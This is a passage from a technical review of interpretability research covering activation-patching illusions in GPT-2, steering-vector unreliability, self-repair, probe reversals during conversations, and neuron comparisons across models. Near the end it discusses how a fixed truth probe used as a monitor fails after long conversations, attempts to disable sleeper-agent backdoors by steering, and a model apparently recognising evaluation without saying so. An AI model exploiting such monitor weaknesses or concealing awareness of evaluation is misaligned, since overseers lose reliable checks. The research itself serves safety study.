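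| What the researcher patches | Activation after the patch | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | yes |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | no |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | no |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | no |

The direction d tracks the concept only through its first coordinate and affects the answer only through its second. So if a patch works along one direction but fails for the whole layer, the model itself may not use that direction.

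### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must choose the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that reflects whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes very little to the task.

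They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 activations, but its output has only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. They therefore split the MLP direction into a part that reaches the residual stream and a part that the output matrix discards. They also separated out the part of the residual stream direction that three important later heads can use.

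| Patched component | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of it that reaches the stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of it that the later heads can use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A 100% reduction means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on the discarded part, which has no effect when patched alone. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

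When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so it is hard to credit the original direction to anything the layer had learned. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components when one passes a signal to the other through the residual stream. The MLP takes the stream as its input, so some pattern in its activations will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can produce almost any vector in the stream, so some other pattern will add a close copy of the signal to the stream. Patching along the sum of these two patterns changes the model's behaviour.

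The same mechanism helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not locate them. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits by intervening on a single direction, and the two methods had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix discards, the intervention produced less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore create a new pathway through a layer that did not store the fact.

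### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions reflect how a network really represents information. Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a good direction may well include a component that has no effect on that output.

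Part of the dispute concerns a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from an input of 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues regard only the first patch as faithful to the network's computation.

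Wu and colleagues applied the discarded-part test to the third unit. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching with the first part alone gives an output of only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

However, this result depends on leaving the first part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5. The corresponding part of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same effective part. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

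Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Calling the MLP direction an illusion therefore assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful.

Wu and colleagues also object to how the experiments measured success. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. A large reduction in the logit difference can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference roughly halves but the right name is still more likely. When they repeated the search and counted switched answers instead, the rate was about 70% in the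 residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so this measure identified the right location.

This is a good reason to report switched answers, but it doesn't remove the problem. Several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with effects as large as the MLP direction's would be enough to switch the answer. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single directions that switched factual answers, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, although patching the whole layer had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues reply that each of these directions came from a single pair of facts, so the search may just have learned to produce the second answer. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

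The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two signals about the names that normally cancel, and that patching one direction changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. But even if this interpretation is right, the layer has almost no net effect on the answer in a normal run, so the third step of the inference still fails.

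### One vector for four tasks

Even a direction that reaches the output may not have one fixed effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors by gradient descent on common language models. The training made example responses more probable and penalised changes to the model's predictions. One of the four tasks was to make responses negative in tone, as judged by another language model. The prompts for this task included a request for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop.

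In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single vector that selectively steered for a different task at each of four sizes. This contradicts the scaling rule of the linear representation hypothesis, under which a vector's size should change only the intensity of a concept. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. Under the hypothesis's addition rule, the sum should have combined the first two tasks.

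A few neurons with different thresholds are enough to produce effects like these. Suppose t is the strength of the steering vector, and a later layer computes

ReLU(t − 1) − 2 × ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3).

This is 0 when t is 1, rises to 1 when t is 2, and returns to 0 when t is 3 or more. A behaviour that depends on it would appear only at strengths near 2, and neurons with higher thresholds could control another behaviour at strengths near 6. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) outputs 0 if only one of x and y is 1, and 0.5 if both are. Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so there are many such combinations that gradient descent could find.

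A researcher who tested Hewitt's first vector at only one size would see an effect specific to one task and might name the direction after that task. The experiment is therefore a clear counterexample to the inference that a direction represents whatever it steers the model to do. It is weaker evidence about how models represent concepts in normal use, because it shows that such vectors exist but not that the model ever produces them. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and argues only that researchers shouldn't rely on linearity.

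Hewitt sees no reason to call averages of real activations or the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more natural than vectors produced by gradient descent. Averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and Hewitt cites evidence that trained vectors steer better and do less damage to the text. The objection that trained vectors are unnatural needs a precise definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt thinks such a definition may exist.

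How well a vector steers seems the wrong standard for deciding whether the model itself uses it. Gradient training found the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP because it was optimising for an effect on the output. The AxBench comparison also showed that trained vectors don't always steer well. A better standard might require that ordinary inputs move the activations along the vector about as far as the intervention does, and that the rest of the activation also looks normal. One could then check whether all four of Hewitt's sizes meet this standard.

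Addition can also fail for vectors that nobody designed as counterexamples. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that combining steering vectors for several behaviours into one largely failed, although adding the separate vectors at different places in the model was more promising. Other researchers have successfully added vectors for personality traits, so each combination has to be tested.

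### When later layers compensate

The opposite error is to conclude that a component does nothing because removing it has little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer.

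In some cases, replacing one layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more. For example, when the output of layer 18 was replaced, layer 20 partly compensated. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

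The amount a layer adds to a logit and the drop caused by removing that layer have different implications. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but removing the layer lowers the logit by only 0.6.

- With a backup, a later layer contributes nothing in a normal run but adds 1.4 after the removal. The small loss hides the fact that the first layer normally does the work.
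- With erasure, a later MLP normally subtracts 1.4 in response to the first layer and stops doing so after the removal. The first layer's net contribution was only 0.6 all along, so the small loss is accurate.

The 70% figure combines both. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs, so the figure does not mean 70% redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same phenomenon in single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit expected from removing the head's direct contribution, minus the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

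Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and tokens. Self-repair was usually incomplete, though sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution and the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, a fixed correction, such as assuming that self-repair hides 70% of every loss, would not work.

Perhaps 30% of the self-repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If r is the scaling factor before the removal divided by the factor after it, then

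change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × head's direct contribution.

With an original logit of 10, a direct contribution of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling hides 0.19 of the expected drop of 0.5, although no later head or neuron has responded. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with values from other text gave r above 1 on 91% of tokens, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them. The choice of ablation therefore affects how much of a component's contribution a test can detect.

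To avoid this error, a researcher can compare the loss after removing a component with the component's direct contribution, measured with later components held fixed. The researcher can also remove likely backups at the same time. These checks matter even more for single neurons, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

### Several explanations of one small network

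Even if a researcher avoids both errors and finds an explanation that passes every test, other explanations may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation.

They found four kinds of ambiguity:

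- Several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network under interventions.
- One algorithm could match several different subspaces.

The number-copying network above is an example of the last kind. Both disputed directions behave exactly as a stored copy of x should when a researcher patches them.

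Suppose a network has to detect whether an odd number of three switches are on. One algorithm checks whether exactly one of the first two is on, then combines the result with the third. Another starts with the last two. Both always give the same output, so only an intervention on the intermediate value could show which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm can fit even the results of interventions.

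Their networks are far simpler than a language model, and it isn't clear whether that makes the ambiguity greater or smaller. A function of three switches has only eight possible inputs, which gives few chances to rule out an explanation, whereas a language model can process an almost unlimited number of texts. But a language model also has far more candidate circuits and subspaces. Researchers have found separate small sets of neurons and connections in GPT-2 and Qwen, which suggests that the ambiguity remains in larger networks.

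### Evidence that would support the inference

After an intervention, it is useful to check whether the whole activation, or at least what later components compute from it, stays within its normal range. Checking only the component along the patched direction isn't enough. In the two-coordinate example, the patch sets this component to a normal value, 0.71, but the resulting activation (0, 1) never occurs on ordinary inputs. The misleading patch in GPT-2 had a similar effect. Along the direction that the later heads use, the MLP's output normally reflected the order of the names only weakly, but it did so strongly after the patch.

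Agreement between methods is also informative if they could have disagreed. Makelov and colleagues found the direction in GPT-2's residual stream by optimising the model's answers, and separately calculated which direction would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads that supply the signal also write to the learned direction. These findings connect the direction to the components before and after it, which a change in the answer alone can't do.

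Such agreement is far from universal. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four methods at five layers, then broke each vector down into SAE entries. The entry for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Steering vectors and SAE entries therefore can't be used to confirm each other here, though the steering vectors aren't necessarily wrong, because SAE entries and their labels also have faults.

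Correct predictions on new inputs are weak evidence that the model uses a direction. The misleading MLP direction worked on new names and templates, and it also tracks the order of the names without any intervention. Inputs the model gets wrong are more useful. If the model uses a direction to choose its answer, the activation's component along that direction should usually match the mistaken answer rather than the correct one. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern at the end of the prompt when models wrongly refused harmless requests.

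A proposed mechanism can also predict mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. Lakretz and colleagues correctly predicted from their account of the number units that a network would fail on the inner verb of a nested sentence. A direction that changed the answer only through a dormant pathway would give no reason to expect that failure.

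## Whether the findings hold for other prompts, conversations and models

A direction or neuron can pass all of these checks on one set of prompts and still work differently on another. Yavuz's neuron groups for two-fact questions, for example, also worked on rewordings of their own question but had little effect on others. Researchers have also tested whether results hold for new instructions, long conversations, and models with different training or sizes.

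### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most steering results are averages, which can hide inputs on which the vector has the opposite effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with one behaviour per set. One set tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, such as 10 dollars today rather than 100 dollars in a week.

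They made each vector by subtracting the mean activation at answers that don't show the behaviour from the mean activation at answers that do. For each test question, they measured the model's propensity, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't. They measured this with seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability.

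Suppose one question has propensities of −3, −1 and 1 when the vector is multiplied by −1, 0 and 1, so its steerability is 2. Another has propensities of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so its steerability is −1, and adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. If six questions out of ten have a steerability of 2 and the other four have −1, the average is 0.8, and the vector seems to work even though it makes the behaviour less likely on 40% of the questions.

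Steerability varied widely within every behaviour tested, and for several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. In some question sets, including the one about rewards, steerability tended to cluster around two values instead of one. Many behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Some of the variation between questions depended on whether the answer that showed the behaviour was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", which has nothing to do with the behaviour itself. Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when they made the vectors, so balancing the data does not solve the problem. A constant preference for one letter cannot explain the effect either, because it would shift the propensity equally at every strength and leave the slope unchanged. These factors accounted for much of the variation for some behaviours, but most of it remains unexplained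 for others.

The result means that a positive average is poor evidence about any single input. However, the share of anti-steerable inputs counts tiny and large reversals equally, and a change in propensity may be too small to change the answer. With a strong enough push, even the same input may give different results. In the *Neuron Persona Library* census of single neurons in Qwen3-8B, about a third of replies under strong pushes changed when only the batch (the set of prompts processed together) changed.

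### What predicts reliable steering

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of the unreliability in the activations that produce the vector. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions of the same kind, using 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it.

Each training question gives one difference, which is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation for the other answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun's first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The table shows three imaginary behaviours with two training questions each.

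| Differences | Steering vector | Cosine similarities | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) | (2, 0) | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| (2, 4) and (2, −4) | (2, 0) | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (6, 0) and (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0 |

All three behaviours have the same steering vector, but it describes only the first one well. In the third, it points the wrong way for one of the two questions.

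The second measure is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering direction. If s is the steering vector and μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the position of an activation a is

κ = 2 × (a − μ)·s / (length of s)².

The average position is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and −1 for answers that don't. If the first group has positions of 0.8 and 1.2 and the second has −0.8 and −1.2, the groups are clearly separate. If the first has −2 and 4 and the second has −4 and 2, the averages are the same but the groups overlap.

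Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher directional agreement and better separation. Both measures come from the training activations, so a researcher can calculate them before steering.

Braun suggests that steering fails when a straight direction is too simple to match the way the model represents the behaviour. That is a reasonable explanation, but the difference in means can separate examples poorly even when another straight direction separates them perfectly, as it did for the positive and negative reviews in the earlier example of films and food. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the model may represent what a researcher treats as one behaviour as several separate behaviours.

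Rewriting the training prompts may not improve steering much. Braun compared seven ways of writing them and found that the resulting vectors had different directions but performed similarly. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be hard with the others. Tan and colleagues tested two models and found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They did not test whether vectors from one model work in the other.

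### New instructions in the prompt

People who steer a model will often use the vector with prompts unlike those that produced it. To test the effect of such differences, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which sets general instructions for a conversation. They compared how well vectors worked with and without these additions.

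Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original conditions usually remained so after the change. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation reflects only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if new instructions halved the steerability of every behaviour. On average, steering was weaker after the change, particularly in Qwen.

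Vectors also carried over less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. The correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but it points to a practical problem, since people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

These results also bear on the linear representation hypothesis. Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so a vector's success on prompts like its training prompts is weak evidence that the model represents the concept linearly everywhere. Tests on different prompts are more demanding, but a vector can fail them just because the researcher estimated it badly.

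### Factuality over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger change while keeping the direction and the question the same. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, using the following procedure.

1. Write yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Balance them so that "yes" and "no" are equally often correct.
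2. Give the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the residual stream at the answer.
3. Train a logistic probe on these activations to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones.
4. Place questions after a conversation and apply the same probe.

To summarise the results, they calculated a margin for each question, the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, and added up the margins. If the scores are 3 and −2, the question contributes 5. If they become −1 and 2 after a conversation, it contributes −3, and the probe classifies both answers wrongly.

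In a first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the margin became negative on science questions outside the probe's training data. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true.

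To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both. They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

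The new probe still classified general questions correctly during these conversations, but its margin became negative on questions about the topic under discussion. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, at the first layer where a probe could reliably detect factuality, and persisted in later layers.

The model's answers also changed. The table shows the percentage that were factual, by the researchers' labels.

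| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because people can dispute the right answer to questions such as whether a model has subjective experiences.

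The representation seems to follow the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues used a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. Gemma's own replies in a similar conversation about consciousness had much the same effect as the script. Science-fiction stories that Gemma had supposedly written at a user's request changed the margin much less. A lasting change in the model's knowledge would not explain why the margin kept switching during the argument.

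Suppose a monitor uses a fixed probe to catch false statements and raises an alarm whenever an answer scores below zero. After the chakra conversation, it would tend to accept false answers about chakras and raise alarms about true ones. Checking it with general science questions during the conversation would not reveal the fault, because the probe still classifies those correctly. Training on opposite-day prompts didn't prevent the failure, so a developer can't assume that adding one kind of unusual conversation will protect against others.

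Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent results for a statement and its opposite. It usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and it was sometimes unreliable on general questions as well.

They also steered the model before it answered. The same intervention had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. These experiments changed activations at a different position from the one the probe used, so they do not show that the model relies on the probe's direction to choose its answers.

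The study covers only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be unusual, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in normal use. The reversals may depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the other questions too unreliably for a useful test.

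### Neurons in separately trained models

Two models with the same architecture and training data can differ because they start training from different random weights. The earlier test of number units in 20 Italian models showed that each model relied on a few units for verb agreement, but it did not test how many of a model's neurons have a counterpart in another model.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. The 300th neuron in one model doesn't correspond to the 300th in another, so they had to match neurons by their activations. They ran the same 100 million tokens through the models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in another. For instance, a neuron with activations of 0, 3, 0 and 1 on four tokens correlates perfectly with one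 whose activations are 0, 6, 0 and 2, because correlation ignores scale.

Only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models, so a description of one neuron will rarely apply to a neuron in a retrained model. The neurons that did match usually had a clear interpretation.

The models could compute the same things despite the low figure. If one model has a neuron for all plural nouns and another has separate neurons for plural nouns that name people and those that name objects, neither of the narrower neurons will closely match the broader one. Models could also represent the same concept along directions that combine different neurons in each model.

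### Moving directions between models

Directions are harder to compare between separately trained models, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Adding a vector from one model to another makes little sense without first working out how their coordinates correspond. Fine-tuned versions of the same model mostly avoid this problem because they start with the same coordinates.

Such versions do share some structure, such as the three attention-head locations tied to emergent misalignment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*

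In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether shared directions could switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting "sleeper agents", which are models with backdoors. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models.

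A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. This is a reason to be cautious about the steering results of Tan and colleagues and of Braun, which rely on multiple-choice questions.

Some models hardly develop emergent misalignment, so a direction that controls it in another model is of little use in them. Nadaf cites an attempt to reproduce the behaviour in 12 open models, in which only two became misaligned consistently across random seeds. The effect was concentrated in the largest models. Another study Nadaf cites found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time, although this was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

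The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found using English adjectives also gave sensible readings on French text, and one of the neurons in Llama's agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages. These observations suggest that representations are shared across languages, but they do not show that an intervention that works in English would change the model's behaviour in the same way in French.

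### What fine-tuning does to neurons

Fine-tuning leaves every neuron in its original place, so a researcher can compare each neuron with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap did this with open models that researchers had trained to have backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired through subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to the trait.

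By comparing weights, researchers identified neurons behind a trained behaviour, and these neurons helped an auditor discover what the behaviour was. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds more widely, descriptions of a base model's neurons will remain useful after fine-tuning. The conclusion fits the evidence that persona vectors form early in pretraining and that emergent misalignment uses a subspace that already exists.

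However, models trained for such experiments may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training on a narrow subject changed their activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When the researchers added this change to the activations as a steering vector, the models produced text that resembled the fine-tuning examples. They warn that these models may be unrealistic substitutes for models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, typically on more varied data.

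Shone and Dunlap compared single neurons with trained detectors and steering vectors. They selected the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that most strongly activated each neuron, automatic descriptions, and estimates of its effect on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did.

Neurons' disadvantage against trained classifiers in detection is unsurprising, because a classifier can learn to combine weak evidence from many activations, while a neuron's weights were fixed before anyone chose the task. Neurons had no such disadvantage in steering, and they may be most useful when a researcher can describe a behaviour but has too few examples to train a classifier.

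### Model sizes and closed models

Researchers have tested some findings in models with about 70 billion parameters, but many neuron-level results come from much smaller ones. The table gives the largest model tested for each of several main findings.

| Finding | Models | Parameters in the largest |
|---|---|---|
| One direction can control refusal | 13 open chat models | 72 billion |
| Removing a few "neurons", broadly defined, destroys language ability | 21 open models | 72 billion |
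| Directions separate true from false statements | LLaMA-2 | 70 billion |
| An axis separates the assistant from other characters | Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | 70 billion |
| Short descriptions predict most neurons' activations | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion |
| Factuality reverses during a conversation | Gemma 3 | 27 billion |
| Steering often has opposite effects on different inputs | Llama 2, Qwen 1.5 | 14 billion |
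| Small groups of neurons preserve verb agreement | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 9 billion |

Extending these results to larger models is risky because several of the results change with model size. Factuality can reverse during a conversation in larger models, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed little sign of this. By contrast, the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found were more general in larger LLaMA-2 models.

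The number of neurons a model needs also grows at different rates in different families. In inneratom-ai's measurements of 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, the number per token rose 20.5-fold in Gemma 3 across a 100-fold difference in size, and 1.4-fold in Granite across a fourfold difference. Each doubling of parameters therefore added about 58% more neurons in Gemma 3 and about 18% more in Granite. If these rates continued, going from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters would multiply the number by about 24 in Gemma 3 and about 3 in Granite, so these measurements cannot reliably predict the number for the largest models.

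In an informal essay, Cammarata makes the broadest claim about scale, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire tested neuron descriptions more systematically, using the 35-billion-parameter model in the table.

The evidence is thinner for the leading closed models, because outside researchers can't inspect or change their activations without the developer's permission. Developers have published some studies of their own models. OpenAI studied persona features in GPT-4o, and researchers at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along the emotion directions changed the model's behaviour. Another Anthropic study, of one closed model family, found directions in the middle layers that steer the output. Elie notes in *J-space, open models* that this study left open whether the structure transfers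 between models and how it changes with scale.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied closed models by describing their activations in words rather than looking for individual neurons or directions. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They applied the method to three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and found cases in which Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions show that the activations of a large closed model contain readable information, but they do not show how many neurons or dimensions carry it.
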